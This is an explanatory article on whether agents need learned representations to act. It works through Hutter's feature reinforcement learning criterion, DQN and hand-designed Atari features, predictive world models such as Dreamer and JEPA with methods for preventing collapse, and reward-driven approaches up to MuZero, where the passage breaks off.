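# Representation Learning as a Prerequisite for Agency

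## Why an agent cannot act on raw observations

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from data which features of its input to use, instead of receiving a list of features from a programmer. In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot. Many researchers consider representation learning a prerequisite for agency because they think a system cannot act well in a complicated world until it has learned to reduce the pixels, words or sensor readings it receives to a much smaller description of what matters. The roboticist George Konidaris (2019) calls the ability to construct such descriptions a precondition for general AI in *On the necessity of abstraction*. Others expect the description to form by itself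 while the system learns to earn reward, and some deny that capable action needs one.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

For example, a robot with one camera might have to carry a cup from a kitchen counter to a table. At each time step, the robot receives an observation and a reward. The observation here is the current camera image. The reward is a number that the designer has tied to the task, such as 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 at every other step. The robot then takes an action, in this case a command to its motors, and the next step begins.

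The robot's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a string that also records the rewards:

hₜ = o₁ r₁ a₁ … oₜ₋₁ rₜ₋₁ aₜ₋₁ oₜ rₜ

A policy is any rule, good or bad, that maps the robot's history, and its goal if it has one, to an action.

The state is the set of facts about the environment that, together with the next action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. In the kitchen, these include the cup's position, how full it is, and the arm's position and speed. The value of a state is the total reward the robot expects from that state onwards under a given policy. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, a cup that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one that arrives immediately.

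The camera shows only part of the state. A kettle may hide the cup, and a single image does not show whether the arm is swinging left or right. Researchers call this partial observability. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes it with two probability rules, one for the next state given the current state and action, and one for the observation given the state. The robot receives only the observation. Different states can produce the same image, so a good policy often has to use the history as well as the latest frame.

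A feature is one quantity that the robot computes from its observations, such as the horizontal position of the cup. The representation is the whole set of features that the robot computes from its history and uses in place of that history. An encoder is the learned function that computes these features, and the vector of numbers it outputs is the latent state. The literature uses the word "state" loosely. *S-RL Toolbox* (2018), a set of robotics benchmarks, uses "state" for any low-dimensional description, whether supplied by an expert or learned by the robot, and Hutter also uses the word for the output of his mapping. Zhu uses separate symbols for the state of the kitchen and the latent state in the robot, and does not assume that they match one to one. This is safer because the two may not correspond.

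In the broad sense used here, a world model is anything that predicts what follows from a given state and action. It may be a separate module, which the robot can use to check whether the cup would tip if the gripper closed now, or implicit in the policy. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) traces the phrase to the environment models of control engineering, valued for supporting planning. Later work extended it to video generators, which are often judged by whether the generated future looks plausible, but a model can pass that test and still be useless for deciding where to put a gripper.

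### The number of possible images

Even a small image can take an enormous number of values. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, called a Deep Q-Network (DQN), to play video games from the screen. They turned each frame grey, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in total. If each pixel can take 256 levels of grey, there are 256 to the power 7,056 possible images, or about 10^16,992. DQN's input stacked the last four frames, partly to cope with partial observability, which raised the number of possible inputs to about 10^67,970.

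These figures overstate the problem, because nearly all of those images are random noise that no game would display. The console's memory gives a better idea of how much there is to know. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a test for agents, gives its size as 1,024 bits, which have about 10^308 possible settings. That is far fewer than the number of possible images, but still far too many to list. The problem is worse in a kitchen, where sensor noise and passing clouds change some pixel in practically every frame, so the robot is unlikely to receive exactly the same image twice.

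Suppose the robot learns with a table. For each history, it records the reward that followed each action, and it later picks the action with the best record. Mnih and colleagues point out that this kind of method eventually converges on the best values but is "totally impractical", because it estimates the value of each sequence separately and doesn't generalize to others. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The history grows longer at every step, so no history ever repeats within one uninterrupted life, and the robot can never reuse what it recorded when it grasped the cup on Monday.

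The claim that histories never repeat applies to agents that have noisy sensors and run for a long time, but it fails for a short, deterministic game that can be restarted. Atari games are deterministic, so a player that restarts the game and presses the same buttons sees the same screens. DQN's evaluators prevented this by starting each game with a random number of idle moves.

### The argument in premises

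The case for learned representations runs as follows.

1. An agent learns only from cases that it can treat as alike.
2. Raw histories are never alike.
3. So the agent needs a mapping that groups them.
4. For complex observations, nobody can write that mapping by hand.
5. So the agent must learn it.

The first premise concerns agents that learn. A thermostat does its job without learning, as does a factory controller whose engineers know the machine's dynamics and can measure its state, so the argument does not apply to either. For an agent that learns, the premise is hard to dispute if "alike" can be a matter of degree. A neural network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs is grouping them, even though it draws no sharp boundary.

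The mapping in step 3 should keep the details that matter to the robot's decisions, such as the position of the cup, and discard those that don't, such as the wallpaper. Hutter's 2009 paper notes that the complete history is always a sufficient summary, because it contains everything relevant, but not a very useful one, because nothing can be learned from cases that occur only once. At the other extreme, a mapping that lumps all histories together makes every case familiar, but the robot would then make the same decision every time.

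Hutter's 2014 paper gives an exact condition under which grouping histories loses nothing. If, for every group and action, the probabilities of the next group and the next reward are the same for every history in the group, then the groups behave as the states of a small decision problem, and the best policy for that problem is also best for the original one. To prove this, let δ be the largest gap between an action's value in the small problem and its value in the original. Both values consist of an immediate reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. The rewards agree on average, and the later values differ by at most δ, so the gap is at most γδ. Since δ is the largest gap, δ ≤ γδ, and with γ below 1 this is possible only if δ is zero.

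That condition is demanding because the groups must predict the future. Hutter's main result relaxes it by allowing groups that predict poorly, as long as the solution to the original problem can be written, at least approximately, as a function of the group. The five-step argument does not establish which standard a representation should meet. Much of the disagreement between those who want agents to learn features by prediction and those who want reward to shape them is about which standard to aim for.

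### Can people write the mapping by hand?

Most early successes of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, estimated value with a simple weighted sum of features that people had designed. *The Arcade Learning Environment* still called the choice of features the most important design issue in its approach to learning from reward. Its simplest feature set divided the screen into tiles and recorded whether each of 128 colours appeared in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. DQN instead learned its features and values together from pixels and game score, and it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Later researchers often went back to learning the two separately, giving the encoder, which produces the features, its own training objective. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement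 Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) sorts these methods into six families and notes that people still often pick the features by hand in robotics and self-driving cars.

This history suggests that hand design lost because learning was better, but it doesn't show that hand design was impossible, which is premise 4. Konidaris offers the strongest argument for that premise. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, receives the board as an 8 by 8 array of pieces, so people have already done the abstraction for it. A robot with a camera would receive quite different images of the same position from a wooden board, a plastic one and a board seen from the side. One could write a board reader for that robot, but a general-purpose robot must also juggle, drive and schedule flights, and no designer can supply a representation for each task in advance. Evolution did not do so for humans either, since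 nothing like chess occurs in their evolutionary past. Hutter makes the related point that small details in an image are irrelevant to someone driving a car but decisive for someone buying a painting that may be a copy.

The best counter-evidence comes from the Atari games that made learned features famous. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's success came from what it learned and how much from what its designers had built into the network. They designed a fixed set of features by hand. A program first finds blobs (connected patches of one colour). For every pair of colours, it then checks whether two blobs lie at a given distance from each other, both on the current screen and between the current screen and the one five frames earlier. This gives about 115 million possible features,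 most of which never occur. Liang and colleagues trained a simple linear learner on these features 24 times in each of 49 games. Its median run beat DQN's published score in 21 games (43%), compared with the roughly half expected if the two methods were equal.

The comparison is rough because DQN's developers reported only one run per game, using the best weights from any point in training. Liang and colleagues judge their own features competitive but probably slightly worse overall. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating Atari as proof that agents must learn their features. The distinction between designed and learned features is also less clear than it seems, because DQN's designers chose the cropping, the four-frame window and small filters that respond to a pattern wherever it appears on the screen.

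A mapping can also be neither designed for the task nor learned. *The Arcade Learning Environment* included a feature set based on random projections, which use randomly chosen arithmetic to map similar-looking screens to the same features. This easily achieves the grouping that step 3 requires, but grouping by what matters for the task is the hard part, and agents using these features play badly. In Pong, a game to 21 points, Liang and colleagues report that agents using this set lost by an average of 19.9 points, while those using an early version of their hand-designed features won by an average of 4.9 after the same number of training games.

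None of this carries over easily to the kitchen. Blobs work in Atari games because the artists drew objects in flat colour. Liang and colleagues concede that objects in natural images break up into many patches. Premise 4 looks false for simple graphics and plausible for photographs, and it becomes more plausible as the range of tasks widens.

Advocates of hand-designed features deny premise 4 of the argument. Those who would let reward choose the features can accept all five steps, but they deny that learning the mapping is a separate task with its own objective. Those who would have the agent predict first also accept the five steps and add a claim about how the learning should proceed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejects step 3, arguing that a robot can connect its sensors directly to its motors and consult the world instead of a description of it.

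### Three senses of "prerequisite"

People who accept the whole argument may still interpret its conclusion differently. "Prerequisite" can mean that representation learning is logically necessary for agency, that it is necessary in practice, or that it happens before agency develops. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

If representation learning is a logical prerequisite for agency, then no competent agent can lack a learned representation. The five steps cannot establish this, because a robot could behave perfectly by following a table that lists the right action for every possible history, without ever grouping anything. No one could build or fill such a table, since it would take too much storage and experience, but it is still logically possible. Proving the logical claim requires a different argument, and several recent theorems are attempts to provide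 one by showing what a competent policy must already contain.

The practical claim is that learning without a representation takes far too much experience or computation. Most of the literature supports only this claim, even where the wording is stronger. Konidaris writes of a precondition, but his reason is that abstraction is the only computationally feasible way for a general AI to learn chess. *The Value of Abstraction* likewise describes abstract representation as an ingredient that makes complex problem solving tractable. Echchahed and Castro report that methods which learn actions or values directly from pixels become less data-efficient as environments grow more complex.

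Whether an agent needs to learn representations depends on the size of its world. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* compares two-layer agents with three-layer agents that can form representations of hidden variables. The two-layer agents reached high rates of correct predictions much sooner, but the three-layer agents generalised better to cases unlike those they had met. Looking for hidden structure therefore wastes time where memorising works. A robot that serves one cup from one spot under fixed lighting might do well to memorise.

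If "prerequisite" refers to the order of events, the agent must learn its representation before it learns to act. This sense is the easiest to refute as a general rule, because DQN learned both together. From the first update, the same errors in predicted score adjusted its features and its estimates of value. DQN still had a representation, and Konidaris rejects the view that such a network simply maps pixels to actions without one. The choice of action depends only on the last layer of processing, and before DQN rated any action, it passed 28,224 pixel values through a layer of 256 units, whose outputs represented the screen.

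An agent can learn features separately from its policy without learning them first. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) describes a system that learns the two independently but at the same time, using a feature extractor that is not trained to reconstruct the image. Echchahed and Castro accordingly distinguish two choices that people tend to treat as one: whether the encoder trains before the policy or alongside it, and whether the policy's objective shapes the encoder.

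The remaining argument for learning a representation before a policy is efficiency. Mnih and colleagues observe that reward is often sparse, noisy and delayed. A robot rewarded only for delivering a cup has no positive example to learn from until it delivers one by luck. Liang and colleagues found that their fixed features beat DQN in some games with very rare rewards, including Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. They suspect that such rewards give a network too weak a signal to learn features and policy together. Camera images arrive at every step, so a robot can start learning features from them before it earns any reward.

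## The case for learning to predict the world first

A robot that has never delivered a cup can still learn that a cup slides when pushed and falls when let go, by predicting what its camera will show next and comparing the prediction with what it then sees. Marcus Hutter, David Ha, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Danijar Hafner and Yann LeCun have all argued, in different ways, that an agent should get its features from prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in which they can try out an action before taking it.

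Prediction gives the robot far more feedback than reward does. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps and the camera produces 84-by-84-pixel images. The robot receives only one nonzero reward, but it has 99 new images to predict, which contain about 700,000 pixel values. These numbers overstate the advantage of prediction, because the counter looks the same in every frame and most of the values teach the robot nothing new, but the robot still gets some feedback at every step.

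Because prediction needs no reward, a robot can also learn from recordings that nobody has scored. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on recorded images and actions. The recorded behaviour may be expert or aimless, as long as it covers enough of what can happen. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the open internet is the only source of physical data that currently reaches the scale and diversity required. Robot trials of the video model V-JEPA 2 test a separate question, whether features learned from watching video are enough for acting.

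A third advantage of learning to predict the world first is that the agent can reuse what it learns for different tasks. A belief state gives the probability of every possible state of the environment, given the agent's history. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an agent with the exact belief state and knowledge of how the environment works can compute the best action for any reward that depends on the state. A robot could therefore use the same belief state to carry cups, wash them or hide them. Features learned only for carrying cups are not guaranteed to be sufficient for the other two tasks.

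No robot can compute the exact belief state of a real kitchen, so a practical encoder has to leave things out. What it can leave out depends on what it has to predict, and advocates of prediction disagree about what that should be. Hutter's agent predicts rewards and its own summaries of the history. Ha, Schmidhuber and Hafner train encoders to reconstruct images, while LeCun wants the agent to predict latent states without reconstructing images.

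### Hutter's criterion

In 2009, Hutter proposed a formula for scoring any mapping from histories to states using only the agent's own experience. The mapping turns the recorded history into a sequence of state labels and rewards, and the score depends on how many bits it takes to encode that sequence, since a good mapping gives a short code.

The basic ingredient is the length of a code for a sequence of n symbols, each of which can take m values:

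code length = n·H + ((m−1)/2)·log₂ n

H is the entropy of the sequence, −Σ θᵢ log₂ θᵢ, where θᵢ is the fraction of the time value i occurred. It measures the average number of bits needed per value. Less predictable sequences have higher entropy, so the first term penalises them. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

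The second term is the number of bits needed to state the fractions θᵢ, which a reader must know to decode the message. Only m−1 of them need stating, because they sum to 1. A sample of n symbols determines each fraction to within about 1/√n, and writing a number to that accuracy takes ½·log₂ n bits. The second term therefore penalises more detailed models. For 1,024 flips of the fair coin, the total is 1,024 + 5 = 1,029 bits, and for the biased coin it is about 485.

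Hutter scores a mapping by splitting the label sequence into pieces, one for each combination of a label and an action. Each piece contains the labels that came next, and he uses the formula to calculate its code length. He does the same for the rewards that followed each combination of label, action and next label. The mapping's score is the sum of these code lengths plus a penalty for the mapping's complexity, and a lower score is better.

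The sum has to include the code lengths of both the labels and the rewards. Giving every history the same label reduces the labels' code length to zero, but the rewards then need a long code. If every history gets its own label, no label repeats, so there are no frequencies to estimate.

### A worked example

Hutter illustrates the criterion with a tiny example. At each step the agent observes a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is only one action, so the agent controls nothing and the example tests only the choice of representation. Each candidate mapping labels the history by its last k flips. Hutter drops the penalty for the mapping's complexity and lets the reward depend only on the current label.

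Since the reward depends on exactly two flips, the best choice ought to be k = 2. Over 1,024 steps, k = 2 gives four labels (00, 01, 10 and 11), each occurring about 256 times. From any label, two next labels are equally likely, so the label sequence takes 1 bit per step, or 1,024 bits. The formula also adds ½·log₂ 256 = 4 bits for each of three fractions per label, or 48 bits across the four labels. The label determines the reward, so the reward sequence needs no bits, but the table of rewards needs another 48. The total is 1,120 bits.

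With k = 0, the labels take no bits. The four possible rewards look equally likely, so each of the 1,024 rewards takes 2 bits, and the three fractions add 15 more, for a total of 2,063 bits. For other values of k, Hutter's formulas with n = 1,024 give the following code lengths.

| Flips remembered | Labels | Bits for labels | Bits for rewards | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,063 | 2,063 |
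| 1 | 2 | 1,033 | 1,051 | 2,084 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,072 | 48 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,220 | 84 | 1,304 |

Remembering one flip is slightly worse than remembering none. It halves the uncertainty about the reward but adds an equally unpredictable label to the code. Remembering a third flip takes 184 more bits than remembering two and does not improve predictions of the reward.

The best mapping also depends on how much the agent has experienced. After only 16 steps, the same formulas give 38 bits for k = 0 and 40 for k = 2, so the agent should ignore the coin until it has more data. Hutter says this preference for simplicity is meant to help the agent generalise, not to make computation easier.

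### Where the rewards enter

Hutter's agent encodes labels and rewards and does not try to predict images, so observations matter only through their labels. Hutter argues that no fixed measure of similarity is adequate, because two images that are equivalent for someone driving a car can differ for someone buying a painting. His criterion instead uses the rewards to determine which details matter.

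This makes Hutter's criterion hard to use as support for learning features without reward. Before the robot's first delivery, every recorded reward is 0. A mapping with a single label then codes the whole record in almost no bits, and any finer mapping needs more. By Hutter's criterion, the robot should at that point ignore everything its camera shows. In the same paper, Hutter derives a second version of the criterion that averages over the labels and codes only the rewards, which ties the features to reward even more closely.

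The criterion also does not specify how to find the best mapping. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, first tested the criterion empirically, using context trees as mappings. These trees look back a variable number of steps through the recent actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, their formula gives 677 trees of depth 4 and about 210 billion of depth 6. They searched at random among the trees in which the current label, the next action and the next observation determine the next label.

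Nguyen and colleagues report that, in four test environments, their method did better than two earlier methods that also summarise histories and was competitive with a third that averages over all trees up to a chosen depth. To get these results, they gave the reward code more weight than the label code. Their trees take short strings of symbols as input, so the results don't show that the same search would work on camera images.

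### Learning inside a predicted world

Neural networks can learn the mapping by small adjustments instead of a search. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) split the agent into three parts. One network compressed each frame into a short vector from which it could rebuild the frame. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, learned to predict the next vector from the current one and the action. A small controller then learned to act from the vector and the memory. In their car-racing experiment, only the controller learned from reward, so the representation came before the policy. Maes and colleagues credit the work with pioneering policies learned directly from such compact latent representations.

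Hafner and his colleagues developed the approach further in a series of agents called Dreamer. Let zₜ be the latent state at step t. The Dreamer model performs three operations at every step:

- encode: compute zₜ from zₜ₋₁, the last action aₜ₋₁ and the new image oₜ
- predict: compute a guess ẑₜ from zₜ₋₁ and aₜ₋₁ alone, without the image
- reconstruct: compute an image and a reward from zₜ

If the robot's arm moves the cup behind a kettle, the new image does not show the cup. The encoder can still keep the cup's position in zₜ, because the previous latent state contained its earlier position and the action specifies how far the arm moved it. Kim describes such models as approximations to the belief state for this reason.

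Training jointly reduces the errors in the rebuilt image and the predicted reward, as well as the gap between the predicted ẑₜ and the encoded zₜ. Reducing this gap makes the latent state predictable. In Dreamer, both zₜ and ẑₜ are probability distributions, so the model can represent that a dropped cup may land on either side.

The policy then learns from sequences simulated by the model. Starting from a latent state the robot actually reached, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state and its reward, and the policy chooses again. After a number of such steps, training adjusts the policy to increase the predicted rewards, using an estimate of value to account for rewards beyond the last step. The model generates no images during this phase, so the sequences take little compute, and the robot can practise thousands of deliveries without risking real cups. As Maes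 and colleagues note, once training ends the policy acts directly, without simulating sequences first.

Dreamer's encoder learns partly from errors in predicting reward, so Maes and colleagues class the method as task-specific. In ablations of DreamerV3, researchers switch off one training signal at a time to test how much each contributes to the features.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA* that reconstructing the image forces the latent state to be as informative about the input as possible, so the encoder cannot settle on an uninformative representation. But every pixel counts equally, whatever it shows. A cup that covers 70 of 7,056 pixels makes up about 1% of the image, so the encoder can reduce the error far more by getting the wallpaper right. Yu, Hu and Xu (2026) similarly object in *QQWorld* that predicting pixels requires modeling low-level detail that may be irrelevant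 to control.

### Predicting latent states instead of images

According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, LeCun holds that reconstruction is never the right objective because it uses the encoder's capacity on irrelevant visual detail. His alternative, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts latent states from other latent states.

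LeWorldModel is a recent and unusually simple example. It has an encoder and a predictor:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

The target, zₜ₊₁, is the same encoder's output for the next image. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². In the published system, each latent state has 192 numbers, and the predictor takes a short run of past latent states instead of just one.

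The loss can reach zero without the encoder learning anything about the images. If the encoder outputs 192 zeros for every image, the predictor can output 192 zeros too, and every prediction is exactly right. An informative encoder can match this only in a world with no randomness. Training can also drift towards this solution gradually. If the encoder halves every latent vector and the predictor halves its outputs, the loss falls to a quarter although no prediction has improved.

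In latent prediction, the encoder produces the target, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to predict. Image prediction avoids this problem because training can't change the observed image. An encoder that gives every input the same output is the neural counterpart of Hutter's mapping with a single label. The reward code rules out that mapping once rewards vary, and reconstruction rules out a constant output in Dreamer, but a JEPA trained without reward has neither of these safeguards.

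Balestriero and LeCun distinguish complete collapse, in which all inputs get nearly the same latent vector, from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary along only a few directions. An encoder that stored the cup's horizontal position in all 192 entries of the vector would show dimensional collapse.

### How to prevent collapse

One way to prevent collapse is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed, but the encoder then cannot learn features it lacks. DINO-WM, a planning system that Maes and colleagues use for comparison, uses a fixed encoder from a model trained on about 124 million images.

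Researchers who train the encoder have mostly relied on stop-gradients. Training can close the gap between prediction and target from either side, and a stop-gradient blocks one of them: it treats the target as a fixed number, so that only the prediction moves. The target usually comes from a second copy of the encoder that trails behind the first. If θ stands for the weights of the encoder and θ̄ for those of the copy, each update sets

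θ̄ ← m·θ̄ + (1−m)·θ

With m at 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the encoder at each update. *JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both devices in a system and applies it to seven domains, including weather, molecules and control.

These devices remove the direct pressure to make the target easy to predict, but a constant output still has zero loss if both copies produce it. Maes and colleagues add that theorists understand the devices poorly because they generally don't minimise a well-defined objective. Cui and colleagues therefore also set a floor, γ, on variation. They compute each latent coordinate's standard deviation σ across a batch of examples and add a penalty of max(0, γ − σ), which is nearly γ for a constant coordinate. With this floor alone, the encoder could still copy the cup's position into every coordinate, because each coordinate would vary enough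 to meet the floor.

LeWorldModel uses neither a stop-gradient nor a trailing copy. Its full loss is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the batch of latent vectors and λ is 0.1. SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced, penalises the encoder unless the latent vectors spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction (an isotropic Gaussian). Testing a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects it onto 1,024 random lines and compares the points on each line with a standard bell curve. A mathematical theorem guarantees that if the projections match on every possible line, the whole cloud matches. When the encoder outputs a constant, all the points on a line fall in one place and the penalty is large. Yu and colleagues show how the penalty acts during training: it pushes the points on each line apart and pulls each of them towards zero.

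Balestriero and LeCun argue that a Gaussian is the safest distribution for features when nobody knows what they will be used for. If a later task needs a feature that varies very little in the latent space, a linear readout has to give that feature a large weight. Standard training methods discourage large weights, so the readout will tend to underuse the feature. Equal variance in all directions avoids this problem for any task.

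Das and Chaudhari (2026) reply in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that isotropic features guard against the worst conceivable task, but natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances.

Das and Chaudhari also show that SIGReg can miss partial collapse. They took batches of 256 64-dimensional vectors, confined them to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to score as well as possible. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every batch as Gaussian, and it still accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions. Testing along more random lines did not reveal the collapse, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did in the 48-dimensional case. Because the batches were built to pass, the experiment shows only that partial collapse can escape the penalty. But they also found that image encoders trained with LeJEPA used far fewer effective dimensions than were available.

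Yu and colleagues found a different weakness in LeWorldModel. The pull towards zero is strongest at a distance of about 1.4 from the centre and fades to about one ninetieth of that strength at a distance of 5, so stray points can stay far out. They found that 31.5% of LeWorldModel's latent vectors lay beyond the radius that 10% of points in a true Gaussian cloud would exceed. Yu and colleagues replaced the test with one that sorts the points on each line and pulls each towards where a Gaussian point of that rank would lie. This cut the share to 12.3% and raised average planning success across four environments.

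SIGReg still penalises constant output, but these findings weaken the claim that the method eliminates collapse by construction. They also leave open what shape the latent distribution should have.

### One model, many goals

LeWorldModel also shows how features learned without reward can serve a goal that nobody specified during training. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, such as the cup on the table, and the encoder turns it into a latent state. The planner then uses the predictor to simulate random action sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal in latent space, and samples new sequences around them. Since prediction errors build up over long sequences, the robot carries out only the first few actions before taking a new image and replanning. The user can change the goal without retraining the model by supplying a different image.

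Maes and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a target position, the model's success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns from pixels but needs a seven-term loss. The model also beat DINO-WM on Push-T and planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM did slightly better on a three-dimensional task with a robot arm and a cube.

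LeWorldModel did worst relative to its rivals on the simplest task, Two-Room, in which an agent moves between two rooms on a flat plane. Both rivals beat it. Maes and colleagues suspect the regulariser, which pushes the model's representations toward a Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions, although the environment varies in only a few. They also acknowledge that planning works only over short horizons and that the recordings must cover the situations the agent will face. The results support the claim that one model can serve several goals within a simulated environment, but they do not show that it could do so in a setting as complex as a kitchen.

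### Predictable but useless detail

Critics object that much of what an agent can predict is useless to it. For example, a robot placing a cup may have a turning ceiling fan in view of its camera. The fan's next position is easy to predict but doesn't affect where the cup should go. The fan is an exogenous feature, meaning a feature of the world that the robot's actions do not change. An encoder trained by prediction may still devote part of its latent state to it.

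Proponents reply that latent prediction is meant to drop detail. Cui and colleagues write that it lets a model concentrate on shared, predictable structure and abstract away noise and local texture. For example, if the latent state included the random speckle that sensor noise adds to each image, the predictor would get it wrong at every step. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss by leaving the speckle out, which it could not do if it had to reconstruct the image.

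This is a good answer for unpredictable detail, but the fan is predictable. The prediction loss does not penalise the encoder for keeping it, and a regulariser that favours variation in every direction encourages the encoder to keep it. Useful detail can also be lost. When Maes and colleagues rebuilt images from LeWorldModel's predicted latent states, the images showed the overall scene but did not fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper.

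Suppose the camera shows both Hutter's coin and the fan, but the latent state has room for only one of them. Latent prediction would keep the fan, because no feature of the past predicts the next flip, even though the coin determines all of the reward. Hutter's criterion would keep the coin, because including the fan does not shorten the encoded reward sequence. Kim states as a general proposition that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting observations but not for choosing actions.

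Advocates of prediction can best respond by making the latent state large enough to hold both the fan and the features the task needs, then letting the policy ignore the fan. This works if the extra capacity takes few resources and the policy can quickly learn which features to disregard. It also fits the aim of serving many goals, because a robot that may one day have to repair the fan should not discard information about it now. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defends a limited role for reconstruction on similar grounds, because a reconstructed image shows what the latent state has failed to preserve, even if a perfect image should not be the final aim. The paper argues that only testing can settle how important reconstruction is.

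## The case for letting reward choose the features

Training an encoder to predict does not make it discard information about a ceiling fan, because the fan is easy to predict. If a robot's only job is to put cups on a table, its designers could instead judge features by whether they help the robot earn reward. On this view, a representation should hold only what an agent needs to act well, and the best way to learn it is from reward.

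Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind make the broadest defence in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To score well, it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite clutter, glare and encrusted food, so it would learn to perceive utensils as it learned to clean.

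Silver and colleagues also argue that agents can learn aspects of perception from reward that labelled photographs miss. The consequences of misclassifying a crocodile depend on whether the agent is walking or swimming, and turning to check for a predator takes time and energy. An agent that learns from reward can take both into account, whereas a classifier that learns only to label images correctly isn't trained to do so.

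This hypothesis is weaker than its title suggests. It is about which goal could produce an agent's abilities, and it leaves open how the agent should learn to reach that goal. Silver and colleagues list representation learning as one possible subgoal and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They also accept that an agent may learn by predicting observations, as Dreamer does, so Dreamer is compatible with the hypothesis. The stricter claim that reward alone should shape the features needs separate support.

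### Models that only have to get values right

Some of that support comes from work on planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on a model that gets values right, even if the model gets other things wrong. Their definition uses the Bellman update, the basic step in many planning methods:

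T v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that a given policy takes in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. E is the average over chance outcomes. Repeating the update makes v converge on the policy's true values. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in that set.

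Suppose a robot pushes a cup, which is equally likely to stop on the left or the right. The push earns no immediate reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both resting places have a value of 8. The correct update is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A model in which the cup always stops on the left also gives 7.2, although it is wrong about half of all pushes. If the left has a value of 10 and the right 6, the correct update is still 7.2, but the faulty model gives 9.

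Each further policy or value function can rule out more models, and Grimm and colleagues bound how quickly this happens. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities contains 39,600 numbers that can vary freely. If the model has to give correct updates for all 4 actions but for only 10 independent value functions, as many as 36,000 degrees of freedom may remain. With 100 independent functions, only the true model remains.

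This freedom matters most when the model is too small to describe everything. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent has enough capacity to represent one, because the fit doesn't depend on how the agent will use the model. They fitted models by maximum likelihood and by value equivalence to data from random actions, learned a policy from each, and tested the policies in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

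These environments were small, and the agent already knew the state. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained with the same loss would also learn good features from raw observations.

### MuZero

The best-known evidence that it can is MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks. In the list below, the superscript counts steps that MuZero simulates from the current position:

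- representation: compute a latent state z⁰ from the observations so far
- dynamics: compute a reward rᵏ and the next latent state zᵏ from zᵏ⁻¹ and a possible action aᵏ
- prediction: compute a policy pᵏ and a value vᵏ from zᵏ

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search from z⁰. The dynamics network predicts the states that promising sequences of actions lead to, and the prediction network evaluates those states. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It usually produces a better policy than the prediction network does alone, so MuZero uses the search's policy as a training target.

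In training, MuZero encodes a position from a recorded game and feeds the next five recorded actions through the dynamics network. At every step it compares three predictions with their targets:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

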